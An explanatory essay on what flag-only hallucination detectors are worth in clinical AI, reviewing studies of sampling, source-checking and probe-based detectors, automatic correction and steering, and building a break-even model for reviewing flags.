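# What a hallucination detector is worth when it cannot fix the output

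## Detectors, flags and what happens after them

A hallucination detector is software that estimates whether an AI model's output contains false or unsupported statements. Some detectors send the faulty passage to a second system, which rewrites it. A flag-only monitor marks the passage as probably wrong without changing it, so a person or another system has to check it and correct any error. Medicine offers good examples because language models already draft chart summaries and radiology reports that doctors may act on.

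In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried out a tool that condenses a patient's earlier notes into a short summary. One summary got the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis wrong. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and doctors usually monitor a moderate case and consider replacing the valve in a severe one. According to Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the summary put "severe" where the chart had "moderate". (The physician's comment that they reprint describes the reverse swap, so the direction is not certain. Either one could mislead a doctor.)

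Suppose a flag-only monitor had highlighted that sentence. The patient benefits only if several more things happen. The physician has to see the highlight, in a tool that people use because they are short of time. She has to believe it enough to stop reading and check, which she may not do if the last ten highlights were false alarms. Then she has to open the cardiology note, find the heart ultrasound and read the grade. In the San Diego pilot, the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the note she needs may be one that never went into the summary. She then has to change the grade to "moderate", rather than delete the sentence or keep "severe" because it matches an old note. Even the right correction makes no difference if the cardiologist has already planned the patient's care from the original ultrasound.

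Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If 80% of the flags on real errors that reached each of these five steps got through it, about a third of the original flags would help a patient (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is hypothetical, but some loss at every step is hard to avoid, and a detector's benchmark score doesn't measure it.

### Hallucinations and omissions

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes defining a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be impactful or benign for the task at hand. An error that is obvious to the user, or that traces back to a known fault of the device, does not count. A streak across a CT scan is therefore an ordinary artefact, but a convincing loop of bowel that an image-sharpening model adds and the patient does not have is a hallucination.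 Writing "severe" for "moderate" also qualifies, since the sentence reads well and only someone who knows the patient or opens the chart can tell it is wrong.

They focus on plausibility because plausible errors can get past the usual safeguards. An AI device could make fewer harmful errors than the device it replaces and still leave patients worse off, if clinicians catch a smaller share of them. A benign error can also become harmful later if it stays in the record and somebody relies on it.

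Plausibility depends on the reader. The same sentence can be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious mistake to a cardiologist, and Granstedt and colleagues leave the cut-off to future studies. Detector research mostly avoids this problem by labelling content as hallucinated if it is false or unsupported by the source, regardless of who would believe it. For judging a monitor, it is more useful to define a hallucination as plausible output content that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on.

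An omission is important content in the source that the output leaves out. The San Diego physicians complained about missing information 46 times and about hallucinations 5 times. One summary did not mention that the patient was being evaluated for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it was based on did. Comment counts don't measure error rates, and the tool ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023 with a small input limit, which caused some of the gaps. But Kahl and colleagues also cite an evaluation on 450 clinical notes that found more omissions (3.45%) than hallucinations (1.47%).

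A detector that checks a summary sentence by sentence cannot flag an omission, because there is no sentence to mark. Finding omissions means starting with a list of facts that the summary should contain and checking whether each one appears. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes such a check, in which clinicians write the list and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each item. *CARE* (2026), a system that puts calibrated flags on individual sentences of medical summaries, also needs a separate step for omissions.

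### How detectors find errors

Sampling-based detectors run the model several times on the same input and look for disagreement, on the theory that facts recur across samples while inventions vary. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that write chest X-ray reports. The model writes one report at a low temperature, which reduces randomness, and then ten more at a higher temperature. GPT-4 counts how many of those ten support each sentence of the first report. For MedVersa, one of the two report-writing models tested, RadFlag flags any sentence that fewer than six reports support. The method requires only permission to rerun the model and set its temperature, so it works on commercial systems whose internals are closed, but it must generate ten extra reports for every one delivered.

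This method misses errors that appear in every sample. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was shown the caecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and answered "Colon" in eight samples out of ten. They compared nine detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). RadFlag scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across five models, so its performance on chest X-rays did not carry over to endoscopy. Detectors that use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words did somewhat better on average, but they too miss errors that the model produces with high confidence.

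RadFlag also has a deliberate gap in how it treats severity. If the report has "mild" enlargement of the heart and a sample has "moderate", the sample still counts as support. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because high-temperature samples often get small details wrong even when the main report is right, so a stricter rule would have flagged many correct sentences. A chart-summary monitor with the same rule would tend to miss "severe" written in place of "moderate".

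Source-checking detectors use a second model to compare the output with the material it should be based on. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a hospital summary into single statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's record for each one, and has a language model label the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. According to one summary, a patient was on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed that doctors had intubated him for a procedure. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. A checker like this should catch "severe" if it retrieves the right note.

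VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' settled verdict for up to 92.7% of the statements from AI-written summaries. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because most of the statements were supported, and those are easy to label. Where at least one of three clinicians had chosen "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Negative verdicts also proved hard in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), where only 45% to 51% of the claims that the checking model rejected were true hallucinations.

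Source-checking requires only the text and a trustworthy source, not access to the model that wrote the text. VeriFact treats the medical record as true and complete, so it would pass a false statement that matches an old charting error and flag a true one that nobody recorded. It also cannot detect omissions. Flags mean different things in different checkers. The model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives a verdict of safe or unsafe with a reason. It must answer "unsafe" whenever missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern unresolved, so some of its flags mean "could not confirm" rather than "wrong".

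A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Researchers train it on activations from outputs labelled right or wrong, and it learns a weight for each number. For a new output with activations h, it returns the probability σ(w·h + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The activations can carry information that is missing from the model's answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that separated dangerous from harmless patient cases almost perfectly, while the model's own answers missed more than half of the dangerous ones. In the endoscopy comparison, a classifier on internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, the best result for all five models, though unlike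 RadFlag it had trained on labelled examples from the same dataset.

An ordinary probe needs the model's internals, which rules out closed commercial models, and it needs retraining whenever the model changes. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid both problems by giving the source, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model, the "observer", and probing that instead. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six different models. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave 0.42 to 0.73.

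However, probes may not be detecting truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the false answers of two small open models by whether they drew on a strong learned association. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but the model reaches it through the same link between Obama and Chicago that gives correct answers about where he studied. For one of the models, detectors separated such errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without an association behind them. The errors that were harder to detect were also more common for well-known subjects. Stock phrases such as "severe aortic stenosis" are a plausible place to look for such errors, though nobody has shown that this example is one.

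### Counting right and wrong flags

Zhang and colleagues report enough counts to show what the standard measures mean. The table scales their MedVersa results from 1,428 sentences to 100 outputs, each one sentence of an X-ray report.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 60 | 86 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of outputs that contain an error before any monitoring, here 36%. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the monitor flags, here 28% (10 of 36). Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag, here 94% (60 of 64). Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 73% from the unrounded counts (about 10 of 14). These figures depend on an answer key that GPT-4 produced by comparing each sentence with the radiologist's report,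 and its labels matched clinicians' judgments on 84% of a sample. GPT-4 also did the scoring for the flags, so mistakes common to both steps may make RadFlag look better than it is.

Nearly three in four of this monitor's flags are right, but a reader who judges it by its flags alone would overrate it. Of the 86 unflagged sentences, 26 are wrong, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a sentence is sound. Likewise, the 151 reports with at most one flagged sentence still averaged 1.9 hallucinations each.

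The same detector has lower precision when errors are rarer, and test sets often contain far more problems than ordinary work does. In Basu and colleagues' data, 132 of 200 cases invented by a physician contained a hazard, compared with 12 of 200 real patient messages. If RadFlag kept its sensitivity and specificity in a setting where 6 sentences in 100 were wrong, it would flag 1.7 of the 6 wrong sentences and 5.6 of the 94 correct ones, and its precision would drop from 73% to 23%.

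The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises a flag. RadFlag's was six supporting samples. With a threshold of four, it flagged 84 wrong sentences and 19 correct ones out of the full 1,428 sentences, so precision rose to 82% and sensitivity fell to 16%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how many flags its doctors will get or how many will be right.

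### Detecting, locating and correcting

If a medical summary calls a patient's aortic valve problem "severe" when it should say "moderate", detection means establishing that the summary contains an error somewhere. Localisation means finding the sentence about the valve, and correction means changing the word to "moderate". A flag-only monitor always performs detection and often localisation. Localisation matters in practice because a physician who gets a flag on the whole document has to reread all of it.

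*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all three tasks, using clinical notes with planted errors. On the English notes, GPT-4o judged correctly whether a note contained an error 60% of the time but located the error only 35% of the time. Doubao-1.5, the best model in that test, scored almost the same on both tasks (78% and 77%). So the gap is not inevitable, and all of these models are well behind the current ones. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each task to separate copies of a model, with another copy to settle disagreements, and reached 77.0% for detection and 71.6% for localisation on a different set of notes.

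Correction is also harder to score than detection. Researchers commonly measure how closely the new sentence resembles a reference, but two sentences can be very similar even when the cause of the patient's symptoms is hepatitis A in one and the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni* in the other. The MedGuards system averaged 0.72 on three ordinary similarity measures but scored 0.55 on a measure that also checks whether the key clinical terms are present.

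## Can the error be corrected automatically?

A hospital has little reason to buy a system that only flags errors if it can buy one that fixes them, and some vendors already offer automatic correction. Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, describes guardrails that automatically revise unsupported claims. The value of a system that only flags errors therefore depends partly on how often such corrections succeed.

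A flag leaves the text as it was, whereas a repair can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose a detector passes everything it flags to a second model for rewriting. Let p be the detector's precision, r the share of wrong outputs that the rewriting fixes, and b the share of correct outputs that it spoils. Errors become rarer only if

p × r > (1 − p) × b

When half of the flags are right, rewriting the flagged outputs reduces the number of errors only if it fixes a larger share of the wrong ones (r) than it spoils of the correct ones (b). The X-ray detector had a precision of 23% in a setting where errors are rare, and at that precision r must be more than three times b. This rule treats all errors as equally serious, so a system that fixes ten trivial slips and adds one wrong dose would still pass.

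### Steering the model towards the right answer

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published the most direct medical test of whether a good detector helps correct a model. They gave two small open models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Each model had to decide whether the case needed action and, if so, what kind. A program searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and counted the hazard as detected if it found one. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%). A linear probe on Qwen's activations had an AUROC of 0.982 on the same cases. The researchers then tried four ways of altering a model's computation while it answered, to see whether its replies would improve.

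Concept steering requires a model built for it. Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and a user can overwrite any of them. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set them all to a fixed value. Turning the concepts off gave the best result, although turning them up should have helped if they did what their names suggest. Turning off 20 random concepts corrected even more errors, but also disrupted more correct detections. Almost all the concepts were already close to inactive, with 99.92% of activations below 0.01, so the model probably did most of its computation without them.

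A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of separate features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Basu and colleagues trained one on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had detected. This neither corrected nor disrupted any of Qwen's outputs, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, they trained the autoencoder on only the 400 cases, and the lack of any effect may mean that the intervention was too weak to test whether changing these features can correct errors.

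The other two methods are nearly the same. Both take the average activations for the hazards that Qwen detected, subtract the average for the hazards it missed, and scale the result to a standard length to get a vector v. While the model writes its reply, they add v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at one layer. "Activation patching" does this at layer 22, which the researchers chose using a logit lens, a tool that translates the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" does it at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

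| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

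(The Steerling rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote.)

At strength 1, the separator vector did no better than a random vector, which corrected 7 hazards and disrupted 7. At strength 10, the separator vector corrected 19 and disrupted 4, the study's best result, but 60 of the 79 missed hazards remained missed. Some of that gain is probably real, because a random vector at strength 5 did more harm than good. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10.

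Even the best result is hard to rely on. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to derive it. More importantly, they don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made the model recommend emergency care for everybody would correct many missed hazards and disrupt few correct detections, so it would score very well in this table.

### How large the gap is

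The study's headline result is a 53-point gap between the information in Qwen's activations and the quality of its replies. This is the probe's AUROC (98.2%) minus the replies' sensitivity (45.1%). Sensitivity depends on one threshold and AUROC covers all of them, so the difference has no clear meaning. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and Qwen's replies 70%, a gap of 26 points.

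That figure is probably still too large, because the program that scored the replies failed to count many good ones. It searched for phrases addressed to a patient, such as "call your doctor". But the prompt described a care coordinator asking about a patient, so Qwen often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better phrase list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of hazards it missed fell from 79 to 39. So about half of the errors that steering was meant to correct were probably right answers in wording the original list didn't cover. Basu and colleagues reply that the original list treated steered and unsteered answers alike. That's true, but it also means some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording.

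The probe's AUROC is also hard to interpret because the hazard and harmless cases mostly come from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that uses no medical knowledge and rates all physician-written text as more dangerous than real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. It would correctly rank every pair with a physician-written hazard and a real harmless case, and the chance of drawing such a pair at random is 132/144 × 188/256, or about 0.67. In another 30% of pairs, both cases come from the same source, and the classifier would get half of those right by chance.

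Basu and colleagues report the probe's AUROC for all 400 cases together, but not separately for the physician-written and real cases, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.982 reflects danger to the patient. Their appendix shows that the AUROC is already 0.96 at the lowest layer, where the model has done very little processing. This suggests that much of the signal came from vocabulary and style. Source and a few telling words together might explain the whole result, but source alone cannot, since 0.98 is well above the 0.83 that source alone would give.

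For a yes-or-no question like this one, steering is also a roundabout way to use a good probe. The researchers trained the probe to predict the physicians' verdict (hazard or no hazard), so its output already answers the question. If it kept its 96% accuracy on new patients, a hospital could use the probe's verdict in place of the model's. A flag on a grade such as "severe aortic stenosis" is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the right grade is mild or moderate. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe to send likely errors to a person.

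In stronger models the comparable gap seems much smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on oncology cases and counted how often a model named the correct next step in its written reasoning but did not follow it in its final decision. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The count covers only text, so it could miss information that is present in a model's activations but never written down. But it does limit how much these models could gain from acting on their stated reasoning.

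### Why a detector may not be a control

Independent work on a much simpler task supports the weak steering results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer up, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly. The researchers then tried to use that information to stop the model from making up answers.

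The first attempt subtracted the average activations for one group of names from the average for the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. The model refused less often and invented more. A second vector, built from the words that typically open cautious and confident answers, cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. It was at about 83 degrees to the vector that most directly triggers a refusal, so adding it hardly moved the activations towards refusal. Rotating the second vector 15 degrees towards the refusal vector worked better. The model then refused 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about plausible ones, and wrongly refused 1.8% of the real questions.

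For output format, by contrast, a single vector both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its answer in extra markup. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle predicts which behaviours people can steer and found that it doesn't. Even their successful version only makes the model decline to answer. That is the right response to a question about Norlandia, but a patient's valve has a correct grade, which no vector of this kind supplies.

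A detector can also find an error without being able to predict whether it will spoil the final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a mistake in an earlier step, such as adding where the problem called for multiplying. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but they could not predict which mistakes would spoil the final answer (0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing). They flagged nearly every corrupted problem, whether or not the model still answered correctly.

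The models' low accuracy weakens this finding. They solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted mistakes lowered that by a few points. Few mistakes therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one, which makes the AUROC imprecise.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs on 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. When the planted mistake was a wrong unit, regeneration corrected 7 answers and made 1 wrong. When the mistake confused the part removed with the part kept, such as using 70% instead of 30%, it corrected 2 and made 4 wrong. The most cautious repair sampled four continuations and kept the one that the probe scored as least like an error, which corrected 4 answers and made 1 wrong.

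After regeneration, the probe fired on only 32% to 39% of the corrupted problems, down from at least 96%, without a matching gain in accuracy. A system that keeps rewriting until its own detector stops firing can therefore end with an answer that is still wrong.

### Rewriting with a source at hand

A system can repair a faulty passage without involving a model's internals by giving the passage and its source back to a language model and asking for a new version. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%.

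However, that comparison involves no rewriting. Llama 3.3 70B answered fifteen questions about each of 100 clinical trials. It hallucinated in 31% of its answers when it saw only the trial's title, 3.6% when it saw the raw registry record, and 0.3% when it saw a curated summary. So the improvement came from giving the model the facts before it answered, and the raw registry record alone accounted for most of it. The same model judged the answers against the curated database, so an error in that database could pass into an answer and still count as correct.

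In a separate experiment on US medical licensing questions, CHECK's detector ranked GPT-4o's answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. GPT-4o then reasoned through each of the riskiest 40% of questions twelve times, and the majority answer was used. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues did not compare this with giving a random 40% of questions the same treatment, so the detector's share of this small gain is unknown.

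Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote discharge instructions from hospital notes, a detector marked unsupported content, and the model revised the marked parts until the detector found nothing more or the process reached its limit. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text then counted the hallucinations.

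| Version | Unsupported additions | Contradictions or incorrect facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Model revises without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCat, which matches medical terms | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision guided by a prompted language model | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Model trained on the revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The detector helped, since revising without one left slightly more hallucinations than before revision. Training the model to prefer the revised summaries worked best, roughly halving the total. But the entire reduction was in unsupported additions. Contradictions, which would include "severe" for "moderate", stayed at 8. The counts are small, so some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt produced 36 hallucinations on the same task, so using a larger model did not remove the need for checking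 here.

Self-critique doesn't need a separate detector. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model answers a question about a patient's discharge notes and then looks for the most significant error in its own answer. If it finds one, it gets an example based on a similar patient's notes and writes a new answer. It then compares the two answers and can keep the original. The researchers tested this with five small models on 962 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

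Three of the five models improved significantly. After an adjustment for the judge's own mistakes, DeepSeek-R1-8B went from 76.9% to 85.9%, Llama 3.1 8B from 92.1% to 94.1% and Qwen2.5 7B from 91.6% to 92.8%. The adjustment is based on only 100 hand-checked answers, and it changes the gains considerably. Without it, they were 5.0 points for DeepSeek, 1.0 for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen2.5. BioMistral, a model specialised in medicine, lost 3 points before adjustment and gained 2.3 after it, and neither result is good evidence of a benefit. Liao and colleagues explain that it had too little room for long notes and could not follow the instruction to criticise itself. The full process took about three times as long as a single answer.

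The most informative result on a stronger model comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines and sent those that failed back for correction. Genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%, which is low for this field, but the correction step had introduced 35% of the remaining errors. About half of the checker's flags were wrong, so the system often sent correct claims back to be changed.

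### Rewriting from memory

Without a source to consult, a model has to repair its answer from what it learned in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to do this. While the model writes a long factual answer, one probe picks out each factual claim and another estimates how likely the claim is to be a hallucination. When the estimate is high enough, the model decides in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. During training, two more probes scored these repairs, and the model learned to produce repairs that scored well.

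Hallucinations fell by 58%, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which had also supplied the labels for the probes. Only 13 of those 58 points came from the repairs. Another 35 came from leaving the repairs in the text, which made the model hallucinate less in later passages, and 10 came from the model inventing less in the first place.

Out of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model still produced, the probes missed 44. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled 24. Retracting a claim was easier than correcting it, but a retraction is closer to withholding than to repair. Still, these results are the best evidence against reading Basu and colleagues' result too broadly. Basu and colleagues changed activations only while the model was answering, and they suggested that training might succeed where steering failed. Prasad and colleagues'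 results support that suggestion, though they come from general knowledge questions rather than patient cases.

Models can also reconsider an answer without any outside signal, with mixed results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that newer models removed about two thirds of their errors on one group of tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on the word game Codenames after revising because it changed too much. A gate that chooses between the original and revised answers can limit that damage. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b answered 82.5% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly at first, 84.1% after revision, and 85.1% when a gate chose which answer to keep.

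Researchers disagree about whether detection or repair is harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found little connection between a model's ability to detect its errors and its ability to correct them. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The models corrected fewer errors when given their own guess about where the error was. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, concluded that detection is the bottleneck. Four open models reported at least 95% confidence, on average, when they made their first mistake in a maths problem, but they readily recovered when given a prompt that expressed doubt.

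These findings can both be right, because Theron used problems that each model was capable of solving. An error on such a problem is a slip, which the model has a fair chance of avoiding on a second attempt, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge can only guess again. This would also explain why the most accurate model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, at 94%, corrected the smallest share of its errors (16.7%), since it had few slips left to fix.

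### When repair works and when only a flag is left

Repairing and preventing errors are both most promising when the system can find the right answer in a written source. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared a model that checked prescriptions with and without reference information about the drugs. Hallucinations affected 42 of 213 prescriptions without the references and 10 with them. Eight of those 10 involved drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs, where the model had to combine information from several entries instead of copying a statement from one.

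Automatic correction is also easier when a program can check the answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), software extracts each mathematical claim as a model writes it and tests whether it holds. If the two sides of an equation differ, the software stops the model, discards whatever followed the faulty step, and adds a note giving both values. The model still has to find the solution itself, but the check is exact and can catch a bad repair. A program can check some medical claims this way, such as a dose calculated from body weight, but not most sentences in a chart summary.

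Correcting an error is evidently not always the hard part, and the surrounding text may sometimes be enough to do it. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 detected 89% of the errors in the main test set, and 95% of its corrections were valid, compared with 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes when correcting wrong locations, perhaps because a report that puts a finding in the wrong place often has the right place in another line. These results are much better than the steering results, even though they came from models that are now old.

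When a detector produces only a score, the system can often do no more than flag the sentence. A probe or a sampling-based detector, for example, can mark a sentence as doubtful without indicating what should replace it. If the source is missing, is contradictory or doesn't cover the claim, a rewriting model has to delete the sentence or guess. If most flagged sentences are actually correct, even a competent rewriting model may spoil more sentences than it fixes.

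The error in the valve sentence from San Diego might or might not be correctable automatically. A repair system with access to the heart ultrasound report could copy the word "moderate" from it. If the report had not fitted within the tool's 8,192-token limit, the system would have nothing to copy. And if an older note had "severe" and a newer one "moderate", someone would have to check the ultrasound to find out whether a cardiologist had regraded the valve or somebody had made a charting error.

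## Working out what a flag is worth

A flag on the valve sentence is useful only if somebody might act differently because of it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard built a theory on this principle in 1966. In his account, information is worth the difference between the result a person can expect when deciding with it and the result they can expect without it. If they would do the same thing whatever they learned, the difference is zero.

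Doctors apply the same principle to tests. *Deciding when to test* (2014), a chapter in a textbook on medical decisions, opens with an emergency department poster that tells doctors to skip a test if they would do the same thing whether the result was positive or negative. According to the chapter, a test is worthwhile only if at least one decision depends on the result and the patient stands to gain more from the changed decision than they risk from the test. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* points out that even a test that changes the treatment is wasted if the new treatment doesn't help the patient.

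In Howard's theory, information never has negative value, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore it without losing anything. But hospital staff have to read a flag before they know whether to ignore it, they sometimes change a correct output because of it, and they may read unflagged outputs less carefully. So a monitor can do more harm than good, and an estimate of its value has to include those losses.

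### The break-even condition

Staff avoid some harm H when they correct an error. They correct it with probability r₁ if it is flagged and r₀ if it is not. An unflagged error may still be corrected because a nurse notices it or the patient rings back. A flag on a real error is therefore worth (r₁ − r₀) × H. A share p of all flags (the precision) mark real errors, so the average benefit per flag is p × (r₁ − r₀) × H.

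Every flag, right or wrong, costs a review, c. A false flag may also persuade the reviewer to spoil a correct output. If this happens with probability b and does harm h, it adds (1 − p) × b × h to the average cost. A flag therefore pays when

p × (r₁ − r₀) × H > c + (1 − p) × b × h

Without the review cost and r₀, and with equal harms, this is the rule for automatic rewriting again. Solving for p gives the break-even precision, the lowest precision at which flags are worth reviewing:

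p > (c + b × h) / ((r₁ − r₀) × H + b × h)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should review an item only if its chance of being correct is below 1 − ρ − c/H, where ρ is the chance that it is still wrong after the review. If a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews and reviewers leave 10% of items wrong, nobody should review an item more than 85% likely to be correct. Lonkar also wants evaluators to count how often reviewers correct a machine's error, accept it, or change an output that was right. A hospital could calculate its r₁ and b from those counts.

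### A thousand patient messages

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages, of which 60 (6%) describe a hazard such as an overdose. A language model labels each message as hazardous or benign. It catches 25% of the hazards and wrongly flags 10% of the benign messages. Qwen had roughly these rates on the real messages in the study by Basu and colleagues (3 of 12 hazards caught, 18 false alarms on 188 benign messages). At the clinic, the model catches 15 hazards, misses 45, raises 94 false alarms and correctly labels 846 messages as benign.

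A flag-only monitor then checks the 891 messages that the model labelled benign and flags any it classifies as hazardous. The table gives the expected counts, assuming the monitor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The second column is for a clinic where only 1% of messages are hazardous.

| | 6% hazardous | 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the model misses | 45 | 7.5 |
| Flags on missed hazards | 40.5 | 6.8 |
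| False flags | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| All flags | 83 | 51 |
| Precision | 49% | 13% |

In the first clinic, about half of the flags mark real misses, while only 15 in 109 of the model's own alarms are right. The second clinic has about as many false flags but only a sixth as many missed hazards.

The operating point of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is an assumption, since 12 real hazards are too few to estimate one for Basu and colleagues' probe. If the specificity were 90%, the false flags would double and precision in the first clinic would fall to 32%. The model's own figures are also uncertain. It caught three of 12 hazards, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 7% to 59%, and the phrase list used to score its replies missed some good ones. At 59% sensitivity, the model would leave only about 25 hazards for the monitor to find, and precision would be 34%.

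The calculation also assumes that the two systems make their mistakes independently. A probe that reads the model's own activations may well fail on the same messages as the model. In this example, shared mistakes can have only a small effect. With a sensitivity of 90%, the monitor misses six of the 60 hazards, and even if the model missed all six too, the monitor would still flag 39 of the model's 45 misses. Shared mistakes matter more when the model is good. If the model caught 50 of the 60 hazards, the monitor's six misses could all be among the model's ten, and the monitor would flag only four of them.

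### From a flag to a repair

We can value these flags using the burden of one review as the unit. Suppose that acting on a hazard in time is worth 20 reviews (H = 20) and that calling in a healthy patient unnecessarily is as bad as 4 reviews (h = 4). Suppose also that staff respond correctly to 70% of flagged hazards, that 10% of hazards would have come to light anyway, and that reviewers wrongly escalate 10% of the messages with false flags. These numbers are invented, and a clinic would have to substitute its own.

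With these values, the break-even precision is 1.4 / 12.4, or about 11%. The first clinic's 49% is far above that, and the second clinic's 13% is only just above it. The next table shows how the net value, in reviews per 1,000 messages, depends on the chance that staff correct a flagged hazard if everything else stays the same.

| Chance that staff put a flagged hazard right | Extra hazards put right, 6% clinic | Net value | Extra hazards put right, 1% clinic | Net value |
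|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | +629 | 6.1 | +52 |
| 70% | 24 | +386 | 4.1 | +12 |
| 33% | 9 | +87 | 1.6 | −38 |

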